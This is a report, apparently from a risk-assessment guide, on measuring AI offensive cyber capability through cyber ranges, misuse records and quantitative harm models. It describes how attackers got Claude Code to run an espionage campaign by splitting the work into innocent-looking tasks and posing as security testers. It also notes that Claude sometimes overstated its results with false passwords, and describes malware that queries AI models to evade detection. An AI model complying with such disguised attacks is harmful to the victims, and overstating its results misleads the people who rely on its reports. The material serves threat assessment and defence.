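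Developers may produce several checkpoints, or saved versions, of a model under one name. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint completed "The Last Ones" twice as often as the first, though ten attempts are too few to show that it was twice as reliable. It was also the first model to complete "Cooling Tower". The Decoder reports that Anthropic's partners also received the newer checkpoint, so an assessor who relied on the earlier report might have underestimated the model these partners were using.

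The completion rate is the right measure for an attack that needs control of the whole network, but it could understate the risk of theft. The first checkpoint's three completed attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven failed attempts averaged about 18 steps each. An attacker who gets that far into a real network may already have found something worth stealing.

Where a model gets stuck also matters. The first checkpoint got stuck in the part of "Cooling Tower" that simulates ordinary office computers, so its failure is weak evidence about whether it could attack industrial equipment.

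A model can fail a hard single-step test and still complete an attack, as Kimi K3 did. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. It never ran its own code on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws, while the best models did so on an average of 20. But it still completed "The Last Ones" once. This attack evidently didn't require writing a browser exploit, though others may.

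GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, shows the opposite pattern. In UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 on single tasks but only as well as the older Opus 4.5 on the ranges. On "The Last Ones", it matched Opus 4.6 until step 11, then stalled. The institute can't tell from this result whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for the next step or couldn't sustain such a long task. Starting a new attempt from the step where it stalled would help distinguish these explanations.

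The token limit affects all these results. Mythos Preview was still making progress as it approached 100 million tokens, so an attacker willing to pay for more might do better. A full-length attempt cost about $85 with either Opus model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which made less progress. At these prices an attacker could afford many attempts, so a model that completes the attack only one time in ten could still be useful.

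Some failures come from the test equipment. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) tested models on a commercial training network with 27 flags. Eight of ten attempts with Opus 4.5 ended with one flag or none because connections dropped or tools froze. Scores can also be too high. A team of Opus 4.6 agents collected 19 flags, but the researchers could accept only 14 as genuine because the agents had found published solutions online. Before using a completion rate, an assessor should check the records of individual attempts for equipment failures and solutions found online.

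### What 6 completions in 10 implies about each step

If the 32 steps are independent and all must succeed, a model with a 95% success rate at each step has a 0.95³², or about 19%, chance of completing the attack. At 99% per step, the chance is about 72%. To complete 6 attempts in 10, a model would need a success rate of 0.6^(1/32), or about 98.4%, at every step.

This calculation treats every failure as final, but a model on "The Last Ones" can keep trying until it runs out of tokens. If an agent gets three independent tries at each step and each try has a 75% chance of success, its chance of getting past a step is 1 − 0.25³, which is also 98.4%. An agent with two independent routes past each step, each of which works 87.5% of the time, has the same chance. Another agent might always get past 31 of the steps and have a 60% chance at the other. All of these agents would complete the whole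 attack in about 6 attempts out of 10.

The 98.4% is therefore calculated rather than measured. It is the success rate per step that a hypothetical agent that never retries would need to match the real agent's overall result. The newer Mythos Preview checkpoint's 3 completions in 10 on "Cooling Tower", which has seven steps, are equivalent to only 84% per step. This figure is lower because the ranges divide the work differently and their steps aren't equally hard, not because the model became less reliable.

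Steps within one range also differ in difficulty. If the steps of "The Last Ones" were equally hard and every failure were final, a model that completed the range in 30% of its attempts would average about 18 steps per attempt. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint completed it in 30% of attempts but averaged 22 steps. This suggests that a few later steps caused many of its failures, although the sample is small. A list of where each attempt stopped would help an assessor find the bottleneck more than any per-step percentage would.

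The margin of error is also large. With 6 successes in 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for the true completion rate runs from about 31% to 83%. The equivalent success rate per step could be from 96.4% to 99.4%.

### The cyber time horizon

UK AISI also tracks progress with a "cyber time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need. The institute estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 has a horizon of 16 minutes at 80% reliability. This means the model should succeed about 80% of the time on tasks that would take an expert 16 minutes, if they resemble those in the institute's tests.

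These tests are self-contained exercises in finding and exploiting weaknesses, not whole attacks. The institute timed experts on more than a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates of the time needed for the rest. It uses a model's results on tasks of different lengths to estimate the task length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. It then fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models over time. Each attempt has a limit of 2.5 million tokens, a fortieth of the budget on "The Last Ones".

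In November 2025, the institute estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months, measured since late 2024. In one year, a 16-minute horizon would grow to about 45 minutes at the first rate and about 94 minutes at the second. The February estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving one out changes it to between 4.1 and 5.0 months.

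Other researchers have found similar rates. UK AISI calculates a doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks from the results of METR, a research non-profit. The firm Lyptus Research found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 for hacking tasks, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. All three use much the same method, though, so they could share its faults.

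Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did too well for the institute to measure their limits. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth as well after the institute removed the token limit. Testers need tasks long enough to make a model fail before they can find the task length at which its success rate drops to 80%. Both models clearly beat the earlier trend, but the tests can't show by how much, or whether progress has permanently sped up.

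Without the token limit, models would succeed too often for the institute to calculate horizons. The limit also makes models easier to compare, but the results understate what an attacker with more money could do. Recent models gain the most from extra tokens, so the measured trend may also understate how quickly such an attacker's capabilities are improving.

A long time horizon doesn't mean that a model can carry out an attack of the same length. The range "The Last Ones" takes an expert about 20 hours, but its 32 steps average less than 40 minutes each. An eight-hour task on one difficult flaw may require more expertise than any of these steps, while the range requires more planning and memory. The institute doesn't use its ranges to calculate horizons because it has only two.

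### What ranges without defenders can't show

UK AISI's ranges had no security staff or defensive software, and the tests didn't penalize models for actions that would set off an alarm. UK AISI and CAISI add that the designers of "The Last Ones" deliberately built in a path to the goal. Completing a range therefore shows that a model can take over a small, poorly protected network once someone has given it access and told it to attack. It doesn't show that the model could get in by itself, that a typical company's network has such a path, or that nobody would notice in time to stop the attack.

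The lack of defenders also lets an agent retry failed steps without being removed. Suppose one agent succeeds at each step 98.4% of the time on its first try, while another succeeds 75% of the time per try and relies on having three tries. The two would get the same score on an undefended 32-step network. If real defenders removed an intruder after the first failed try, the first agent would still complete 60% of its attacks, but the second would complete about one in 10,000.

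Real defenders rarely respond that quickly, and many alerts go unread. But testers could record how many failed or conspicuous actions a model takes while pursuing its goal. Two models with the same completion rate might differ greatly in this number, and the one that takes fewer such actions would be more worrying.

A hardened target, which has strong built-in protections, is also different from a defended one, where people try to detect attackers and shut them out. In OpenAI's expert-led tests, Astra worked for 29 hours before its first successful attack on a hardened browser. The version it attacked lacked some of the usual protections, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. The experts gave it no ideas or technical direction. This is strong evidence that a model can work alone on a difficult problem for a long time, but Astra was attacking software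 in a laboratory that nobody was defending.

### Results from ranges with defenders

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran the same attacks with and without AI defenders. Claude Opus 4.6 was the attacker, and the defenders could change security settings, block connections and respond to signs of an intrusion. The table shows how many flags the attacker captured in an hour on two simulated networks.

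| Network | No defender | One defended machine | A defender on every machine | One defender controlling every machine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 computers | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 0 of 6 |
| 30 computers | 20 of 30 | 18–21 of 30 | 0 of 30 | 0 of 30 |

Defending a single machine achieved little, because the attacker could go around it. On the smaller network, the attacker got in through a second web server with the same weakness. A test of whether it could break into the defended server would have recorded a failure, even though the attacker went on to capture most of the flags.

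Defending the whole network stopped the attacker completely, but on the larger network the defenders did this by making every server unreachable. A real company's customers and employees would have lost access too. The researchers scored only the flags, so they did not penalize the defenders for this.

The team also used two more realistic exercises from CYBER RANGES, which trains military and government clients. In a military intelligence exercise, the attacker took over all 16 computers when there was no defender and none when there was one. In a corporate exercise, a defender running Opus 4.6 reduced the number of captured computers by 45% and slowed the attacker to a third of its earlier speed. A smaller model, alias2-mini, detected the intruder ten times faster than Opus 4.6, but it did not change the passwords and locked itself out of machines it was defending. The attacker captured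 11 of 13 computers, the same number as with no defender.

These defenders had advantages that many companies lack: a full description of the network, administrator access and, in the CYBER RANGES exercises, a 30-minute head start on the attacker. Everyone on the research team works for CYBER RANGES or the security company Alias Robotics, so independent tests would be valuable. The paper's summary reports that defenders cut the attacker's success to between 0% and 55%, but this range leaves out the tests with one defended machine, in which the attacker captured 60% to 70% of the flags.

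The experiment shows that the same attacker can go from complete success to complete failure when the defence changes. It doesn't show that ordinary companies are safe from Opus 4.6, or how stronger models would do. Irregular's scenarios provide some evidence about a stronger model, Astra, which had an average success rate of 59% even though the scenarios include monitoring tools that react to the attacker. But Irregular's results don't separate the scenarios by strength of defence, so we can't use the 59% to estimate Astra's success against a well-defended company.

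UK AISI plans to build ranges with active monitoring, software that detects attacks on individual computers, and live responses to incidents. Sperisen and colleagues also recommend testing against active defenders. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues expect defended ranges to stay difficult as AI improves, because the defenders will improve too. But if testers upgrade the defender whenever a stronger attacker appears, scores would be harder to compare over time, because an unchanged score could mean that both have improved or that neither has. Testing each new attacker against the same older defender, as well as the newest one, would distinguish these cases.

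## Checking the steps against recorded misuse

Cyber range tests show what a model can do when told to attack, but not whether criminals use AI that way. AI companies and security firms keep records of real misuse, which an assessor can compare with the assumptions in a threat model, such as which attackers use AI and at which steps.

If a threat model assumes that criminals don't use AI to move through networks, a single well-documented case proves that assumption wrong. A lack of recorded cases is weaker evidence that the assumption is right, because attackers may have used another company's model or gone unnoticed.

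### Anthropic's study of 832 accounts

*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic found the accounts through automated detection and its own investigations. The researchers, who work for Anthropic, excluded banned accounts with too little detail to match to ATT&CK. They summarised what each remaining account had done and looked for ATT&CK techniques in the summaries, which gave 13,873 observations covering 482 techniques and all 14 tactics.

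| What people used AI for | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Avoiding detection (any technique) | 84.4% |
| Developing malware | 67.3% |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7% |
| Collecting data from a compromised computer | 55.9% |
| Disabling or bypassing security tools | 54.9% |
| Lateral movement | 6.5% |

The 67.3% is 560 accounts, but they didn't all produce finished malware. The category also covers custom scripts and tools that manage online accounts automatically. The figures also don't show that more than half of the accounts broke into a computer and took data from it. Someone who asks for help with a program that steals files is using AI to write malware, even if ATT&CK lists file theft as a later step and the program never reaches a victim.

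The low figure for lateral movement is also hard to interpret. Only 54 of the 832 accounts used AI for it, but an attacker who never gets into a network has no reason to ask for help moving through it. If, for example, only 80 of the accounts belonged to attackers who got that far, about two-thirds of those accounts used AI for lateral movement. Anthropic may also have missed some cases, because a command to log in to another machine looks like an administrator's normal work and is harder to recognize as misuse than a request for code that hides from antivirus software.

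How the researchers chose accounts probably affects the results too. Someone who asked one question and gave up would leave too little detail to include, so the typical account in the study may be more active than the typical misuser's. An account also isn't always one attacker, since a group can use several accounts.

### What the risk score measures

Guru and colleagues scored each account from 0 to 100. They gave up to 35 points for the threat from the user, including intent, skill and attempts to avoid detection. They gave up to 35 more for how much the model could help and which interface the user had, with the most points for tools that can automate actions. They gave up to 30 for actual or potential harm.

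Security analysts often multiply such factors, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so someone who has written working malware but not used it could score 70 even with no points for harm. Adding is sensible for deciding which accounts to investigate, but the researchers say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so an assessor can't use them as probabilities in an estimate of harm.

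The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Attackers may have become more dangerous, but Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection could explain part of the rise. Better models could also explain part of it, because the score depends partly on how much the model can help, so a person who made the same requests in both halves could have scored higher in the second.

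A small change in scores can also cause a large change in the share above a cut-off. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average rise of about 6 points would raise the share from 33% to 56%.

People's requests changed less. The median account used AI for 16 techniques in both halves, and the most common ones stayed much the same. Account discovery, which usually means looking for user accounts inside a network, rose by 8.9%, while phishing fell by 8.6% and the category that includes malware development fell by 12%. This suggests a modest shift towards work inside networks. These figures are better evidence about the steps than the risk ratings are, because they don't depend on how Anthropic weights the steps.

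Future figures may be harder to compare with current ones because Anthropic has expanded its detection of the techniques associated with high scores. Next year it could find more of these techniques even if attackers don't use them more often.

Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled people used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company concludes that the number of techniques no longer reveals much about an attacker's skill. But the count includes only what people asked Claude to do, and an expert may do the rest without AI. Claude also graded each person's skill from their prompts and tools. The small gap shows that beginners and experts ask for help with a similar range of tasks, not that they can carry out similar attacks.

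### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

The study gave its maximum score of 100 to a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the group to the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed only a handful of successful intrusions, though some press reports said the group had breached all of its targets.

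The hackers built a framework around Claude Code that divided each attack into small tasks and used the results of one task to set the next. Each task looked legitimate by itself. The hackers also told Claude that they worked for security companies and were testing their clients' defences.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Chose the organisations and persuaded Claude to take part |
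| Reconnaissance | Mapped the systems of several targets at once | Gave general direction |
| Finding and exploiting flaws | Found flaws, then wrote and tested exploits | Approved the attack on the real system |
| Stealing passwords and lateral movement | Collected passwords and tested where they worked | Reviewed the passwords and approved access to sensitive systems |
| Collecting data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by value | Approved what to take |
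| Documentation | Recorded the operation | Apparently passed access to other teams |

Anthropic estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its work. In a shorter account, Anthropic says people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

These figures leave out the work of building the framework. In CyberScoop's *China's ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, the head of Anthropic's threat intelligence team, calls this the hardest part and says people did it. He thinks the operation would have needed a team of about ten without AI. If his estimate is right, this is strong evidence of throughput uplift, but not of a beginner gaining a state's abilities, because the people who built the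 framework were already skilled.

Claude sometimes claimed to have found passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery, so the hackers had to check its results. In a capture-the-flag test, the grader would reject a false answer immediately, so an assessor who uses such tests to estimate how much human work an attack still needs could miss the time spent checking.

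### What outside experts disputed

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, the technical traces that would let other companies look for the same attackers. He also said the techniques were standard and defenders could already detect them. Klein told CyberScoop that Anthropic had shared the indicators privately. This may have helped the companies that received them, but it didn't let the public check Anthropic's account.

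Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, thought the disclosure was valuable but said it didn't show which tasks AI had accelerated. This is the most important objection for a threat model. The hackers relied mostly on open-source security tools, some of which already automate a lot of work. If a scanner could have found the same flaws in the same time without Claude, using Claude for that task gave the hackers no advantage.

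Others doubted the campaign's importance more generally. heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* quotes Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, who didn't believe that attackers could get models to do what nobody else can. In response to criticism of the tools, Lawfare argued that open-source software is what one would expect such a group to use. Both the critics and Lawfare could be right about the tools, because an attack can use ordinary software and still need unusually few people.

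Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, asked why a Chinese state group would use a closely monitored American model instead of a private one. She suggested the hackers wanted someone to notice. This is speculation, but if she is right, the campaign is a poor guide to what such groups do when they try to stay hidden.

### What ATT&CK leaves out

The group GTG-1002 used 30 techniques from 13 tactics in MITRE's ATT&CK framework. Dozens of medium-risk accounts had similar counts, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30 techniques. Guru and colleagues argue that the group stood out because the AI it used, Claude, linked the steps together. Claude ran a tool, interpreted the result and decided what to try next. ATT&CK has no category for this, and Anthropic is discussing possible changes with MITRE.

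All 13,873 observations fit existing ATT&CK categories. The researchers were looking for ATT&CK techniques, though, so this isn't evidence that the catalogue is complete.

A revised decomposition could keep the same steps but record who chose each action, who carried it out, who checked the result and how long it took to start the next step. Suppose one attacker copies exploit code from a chatbot and runs it by hand, while another has an agent that writes the code, runs it and uses the access it gains. Both might get the same ATT&CK entry. The added details would show that the first attacker can handle only one victim at a time, while the second could attack many at once.

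It would also help to treat building the framework as a separate step. ATT&CK would group this with ordinary malware under Resource Development, which hides the part Klein called the hardest. That step can suddenly become easier when someone publishes a framework that others can use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that publicly available frameworks now reproduce much of what GTG-1002 built, and that every class of attacker Anthropic investigated has adopted a similar approach. A threat model from late 2025 based on the assumption that only a state could build such a framework would now need changing.

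The extra information may be difficult to get. A victim's logs might show that an intruder reached ten computers in a minute, which suggests automation, but often only the AI provider can see whether an AI model or a conventional script selected those computers.

### More recent cases

Anthropic's 2026 report covers activity from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable and says they aren't typical. This may be why AI directly carried out or coordinated most of the operations in the report, while few people in the 832-account study used AI for the later steps. An assessor could use the newer cases to see what the most advanced attackers are doing, but not to estimate how many attackers do it.

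A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used AI agents to check whether security products were detecting its malware. If they were, the agents changed and rebuilt the malware until it was no longer detected. A group that can keep retrying with feedback may need much less skill from the model. An assessor who relied on Irregular's short tests, in which GPT-6 Astra was hardly better at evasion than the model before it, might therefore overestimate how much detection would keep slowing attackers down. The case doesn't prove that detection has stopped working, since Anthropic says only that attackers could "at least in theory" do this faster than defenders can respond.

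Another case concerns exploits. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes an automated search for flaws, run partly by undergraduates at a Chinese university, that produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month. If most were real, this would be much stronger evidence of uplift than requests for help with scripts from hundreds of accounts. However, AI models often report flaws that turn out to be harmless.

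### Malware that calls AI models

In all these cases, attackers used AI to prepare or run an operation. Google has also found malware that contacts an AI model while running. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) describes the first four examples in the table. The fifth comes from the February 2026 edition and the last from the May 2026 edition.

| Malware | What it uses AI for | What Google observed |
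|---|---|---|
| PROMPTFLUX | Rewriting its own code to avoid detection | Still in development and unable to compromise a network |
| PROMPTLOCK | Writing parts of a ransomware attack as it runs | A proof of concept |
| PROMPTSTEAL | Writing commands that collect documents and system information | Russian government hackers used it against Ukraine |
| QUIETVAULT | Searching an infected computer for more passwords and keys | Attackers used it in real operations |
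| HONESTCUE | Writing the code that downloads and runs more malware | Probably a proof of concept by one person or a small group |
| PROMPTSPY | Interpreting an Android phone's screen and choosing what to tap | A working backdoor, but not found in any app on Google Play |

PROMPTSTEAL was the first malware that Google saw querying a language model in a live operation. It isn't clear that this helped the attackers much. The model wrote short commands to gather files, which a programmer could have put in the malware from the start. Generating them each time might make the malware harder to recognise, but it also makes the malware depend on an outside service that can cut off access.

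An assessor should separate malware that AI helped to write from malware that uses AI when it runs. The first may look completely conventional on a victim's computer. The second can adapt to what it finds there, so the assessor should count the AI's help in the later stages of the attack. PROMPTSPY is the clearest example, because the model chooses actions that a human operator would otherwise choose.

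### Frequent use and uplift

Two-thirds of the accounts in Anthropic's study used AI to develop malware, but this does not show that AI helps attackers most at this step. People often ask a model for things they could already get, and the parts of malware were already easy to obtain. GTG-1002, the highest-scoring group in the study, relied mainly on existing tools and developed little custom malware.

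Suppose that 67 out of 100 attackers use AI to write malware they could have bought, while one uses it to find a zero-day that none of them could have found otherwise. The first use is more common, but only the second makes a new attack possible. The 67 attackers may still save time and attack more victims, which is a reason to measure how much time they save as well as how many requests they make.

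A rare use can still be important. If a new model can help with a step that earlier ones couldn't, last year's low figure for that step won't reflect the new risk.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported a campaign in which a Chinese-speaking hacker used an agent running on the Chinese model DeepSeek to search for targets and start attacks without human help. However, the confirmed impact came from manual exploitation, so counting the AI's actions would have made the automated search look like the most important part. Anthropic's data would not have included the DeepSeek activity.

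Comparing records of the same group from before and after it started using AI can provide better evidence of uplift. Google reports that an Iranian state group, TEMP.Zagros, moved from public tools to custom malware and used Gemini for research to support this work. The timing is consistent with uplift, although the group might have made the change anyway. Using Gemini also exposed the group, because the hackers gave it a script containing their server's address and an encryption key, which helped Google disrupt their operation.

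Advertisements on criminal forums offer another check. Google Threat Intelligence Group found that sellers promised much the same capabilities for many AI tools as for conventional ones, and that almost every notable tool offered help with phishing. If AI had given ordinary criminals something they couldn't buy before, such as a reliable supply of zero-days, sellers would have had good reason to advertise it. But Google published this in November 2025, so it doesn't cover later advertisements, and a group that had such a tool might keep it private instead of selling it.

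By May 2026, Google had found criminals with a zero-day exploit that it believed they had developed with AI, though probably not with Gemini. They planned to use it against many victims, but Google's discovery may have prevented this. Google inferred AI's role from the code, which included unusually detailed explanations and an invented severity score. These features suggest that AI wrote at least some of the code, but they are weaker evidence that the criminals needed AI to find the flaw.

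The exploit was also far from elite, since it bypassed two-factor authentication (the extra check after a password) but worked only for someone who already had valid login details. It is still better evidence about the exploit bottleneck than the number of people who ask for help with malware. If AI is weakening that bottleneck, investigators should start to find more criminal groups with their own zero-days, and eventually some with exploits that only governments and spyware companies have had until now.

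## Estimating harm from the results

Test results and misuse records show which steps AI helps with, but not how much damage would result. To estimate that, an assessor also has to estimate how many people would attack, how often they would succeed and how much damage each success would do. SaferAI and GovAI have each published a method. SaferAI builds its estimates from the individual steps of nine kinds of attack, most of them familiar crimes. GovAI leaves out most of the steps and estimates the risk of one rare disaster, a destructive worm.

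### How one weak step limits an attack

Suppose an attack has five steps, and an attacker who reaches each one has a 90%, 90%, 10%, 90% and 80% chance of completing it. The chance of completing the whole attack is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.058, or 5.8%.

If an AI model raises the chance of success at the third step from 10% to 50%, the chance that the whole attack succeeds rises to 29%. If a different model makes success certain at the other four steps but doesn't help with the third, the chance for the whole attack rises only to 10%. The second model might look more impressive in tests, because it would get perfect scores on four of the five skills.

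Improving a step can multiply the total by at most one divided by the step's current chance of success. That limit is 10 for a step that succeeds 10% of the time and 1.11 for one that succeeds 90% of the time. To save work, Murray and colleagues don't ask experts how AI would change a step that already succeeds at least 85% of the time, because perfecting it would raise the total by at most 18%. This is sensible for one step, but if a scenario had four steps at 85%, perfecting all of them would nearly double the attacker's chances, and the estimate would leave out that increase.

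### SaferAI's method

Murray and colleagues calculate the expected yearly loss from a type of attack by multiplying the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage from a successful attempt.

The method has six steps. The researchers choose the scenarios, then divide each into the four factors and the ATT&CK tactics that the attack needs. They estimate the baseline risk without AI. They then pick benchmarks that indicate what an AI model can do, and ask experts how each factor would change if attackers had a model with a given score. Finally, they combine the answers into a range of possible losses.

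*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) explains how SaferAI's method differs from Google DeepMind's framework. DeepMind looks for steps that use at least 10% of an attack's resources and assesses how much AI reduces the resources they need. SaferAI instead estimates the likelihood of each step, partly because its researchers want a method that also works for other dangers, such as biological weapons. Likelihoods also make it easier to include a step that an attacker could not do before.

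The researchers mostly used figures from the previous two or three years for the baseline, which they treat as a time before attackers widely used AI. One specialist reviewed each scenario. The data are poor because attackers don't publish their failures and victims often hide attacks or never notice them. There are few figures on how often a particular kind of attacker fails at a particular step.

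The researchers then put each scenario into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show how uncertain quantities depend on one another. Benchmark results are at the top, with arrows to the number of attackers, the damage, each ATT&CK tactic and so on. For example, criminals might have a 30% chance of getting into a firm if their AI model can solve only easy benchmark tasks, and a 60% chance if it can solve hard ones. When someone enters a benchmark result, a computer can recalculate everything that depends on it.

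Arrows also join each tactic to the one before it. For example, experts estimate the chance of lateral movement only for attackers who have succeeded at the previous tactic. In the model, a failure at any tactic ends the attack, so these attackers have succeeded at every earlier tactic too. Estimating this way should prevent the error that comes from multiplying average success rates when some attackers are good at everything and others at nothing, but only if the experts actually picture the attackers who got that far.

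A Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates by repeatedly picking a possible value for every factor and multiplying them. Each run takes all its values from one expert, because someone who expects AI to help a lot with one step often expects the same of others, and mixing experts within a run would hide this.

### Turning a benchmark score into a risk level

Murray and colleagues considered two dozen benchmarks and used two, Cybench and BountyBench. They rejected most of the others because the questions were multiple choice or because an AI model graded the answers. Cybench is a set of capture-the-flag tasks, with difficulty measured by the time the fastest human team needed. BountyBench uses real flaws for which companies had paid rewards. Its tasks have no reliable order of difficulty, so the researchers had an AI model rank them in four ways and merged the results.

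The researchers had to order the tasks by difficulty because the network uses the hardest task that the AI model can solve, rather than its percentage score, and assumes that the model can solve every easier one. Real models sometimes fail easier tasks and solve harder ones. The best BountyBench result the researchers knew of came from an OpenAI coding agent that had solved five tasks, which they ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st easiest out of 47. These ranks add up to 113. The numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and adding 15 would make 120, so they treated the agent as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

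The agent had solved only two of those 14 tasks, along with three much harder ones. If the harder tasks resemble the step that holds attackers back, this conversion omits the most important part of the result.

Neither benchmark tests social engineering (tricking people into helping an attacker), which several of the scenarios need. The researchers still used the two benchmarks for the social engineering steps, assuming that a model's technical ability gives some indication of its other abilities. Current AI raised the estimated risk most in the scenario of an amateur's phishing attack, so the largest increase comes from a skill that the benchmarks don't measure.

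### Ransomware against small firms

Human experts estimated the effect of AI for only one of the nine scenarios. In that scenario, a group of about ten criminals uses a flaw in a public web application to break into a firm with 75 to 250 employees, copies its data, encrypts its files and demands about $100,000.

SaferAI invited 43 security specialists and nine took part. For each of ten factors, they considered five benchmark tasks of increasing difficulty. For each task, they gave their best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between the two, so each expert had to make 50 such estimates. They then discussed their reasons in an online workshop and answered again, which is a form of the Delphi method.

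Their arguments show how much of the risk lies outside the technical steps:

| Factor | Why AI might raise it | Why it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | Newcomers could start with old, published ransomware | Established gangs choose their partners, and one asked for a deposit of one bitcoin |
| Attempts per group | AI could do the slow work of finding flaws and writing exploits | More attacks could attract the police |
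| Getting in | The harder benchmark tasks resemble real break-ins | The easier tasks show almost no relevant skill |
| Lateral movement | AI could automate hours of trial and error | Trial and error can set off alarms |
| Getting the victim to pay | AI could find more sensitive data or write better threats | Company policy often decides, and victims can use professional negotiators |
| Cost of recovery | An intruder who gets further does more damage | Small firms' networks are so open that intruders already reach most of them |

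The experts started from about 200 groups of this type. A simplified calculation shows how the factors combine. Suppose each of the 200 groups attacks 50 firms a year, 10% of the attacks succeed, and each success costs the victim $500,000. (Only the number of groups comes from the study.) The expected loss is

200 × 50 × 0.1 × $500,000 = $500 million a year.

Suppose AI raises every factor by 20%, to 240 groups, 60 attempts each, a 12% success rate and $600,000 of damage per successful attack. No single increase looks alarming, but together they double the loss to about $1.04 billion.

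The experts in the study also expected AI to raise the total loss, and they expected a model that could solve all the benchmark tasks to raise it much more than the best models of October 2025 would. Their estimates of the total had a long upper tail, with a minority of very high values raising the average above at least three-quarters of the simulated outcomes.

Some answers were odd. One expert estimated a factor with AI at a third of its baseline without AI. Another gave the same answer for every benchmark task, however hard. With only nine experts, a few answers like these can noticeably change an average.

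### Simulated experts

For the other eight scenarios, Murray and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 in place of human experts. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary specialists with different backgrounds and asked it to answer as each one. One human specialist then checked its answers for implausible values.

Both human experts and an AI model estimated the factors in the small-firm scenario. For probabilities, such as the chance of getting into a network, the AI model's answers were within 6% of the humans' on average. For quantities, such as the number of attackers, its answers were up to 70% lower. Because the method multiplies the factors, these differences compounded, and the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the AI model's.

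The results for eight scenarios come from an AI model that gave much lower estimates than people did in the only available comparison. Nobody knows which estimates are closer to the truth. The model also sometimes predicted less risk from an AI that could solve a harder task, even though it had been told that this AI could solve the easier ones too.

### Which factor drives the increase

To see which factor mattered most, the researchers compared the factors' logarithms, which add when the factors multiply. Suppose AI doubles the number of attackers and raises their success rate by half, so the total triples. The share due to the number of attackers is ln 2 ÷ ln 3, or 63%, and the other 37% is due to the success rate.

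No single factor was the main cause of the change in all nine scenarios. A factor that explained most of the change in one scenario often had little effect in another, or even fell. The only consistent result was that the number of attempts per attacker was never the most important factor. In the simulated experts' estimates, criminals would hold back because they feared the police or lacked the infrastructure for more attacks. This is surprising, since recorded cases such as GTG-1002 suggest that AI lets a small team attack many targets at once.

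The researchers divided the chance of success by tactic and found that Execution, Impact and Initial Access had the most influence. Lateral Movement and Privilege Escalation were also important in the detailed results. Resource Development, the tactic that includes malware writing, is not among them, partly because the researchers sometimes assume that it always succeeds.

The paired scenarios provided mixed evidence on whether AI would let criminals attack bigger victims. With AI, more groups attacked small firms, and they succeeded much more often. The number of groups attacking large firms hardly changed.

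### Why two of the estimates fell

The models gave a lower risk with current AI than without it for two scenarios, ransomware against large firms and espionage by a leading state. The espionage result is especially strange, since the researchers included only scenarios in which they expected AI to help, and chose this one because AI might make it easier to produce malware that keeps rewriting itself.

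Part of the explanation is that the simulated experts thought current AI tools would mislead or slow down highly skilled attackers. The rest is a side effect of the arithmetic. For quantities such as damage, Murray and colleagues use a distribution whose average is

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6.

Suppose the baseline damage from an attack is most likely $200,000 but could be anywhere from $100,000 to $1.5 million. The small chance of a very expensive attack raises the average to $400,000. Now suppose a simulated expert says that AI doesn't change the most likely value but gives a narrower range, from $150,000 to $250,000. The average falls to $200,000, so AI appears to have halved the damage even though the expert never said it would reduce damage.

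Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often narrowed the ranges in this way. The same fault could also have lowered the estimates in scenarios where the total still rose, but it would be harder to notice there. A reviewer can check for it by comparing the baseline and AI-assisted ranges as well as the averages.

### GovAI's formula

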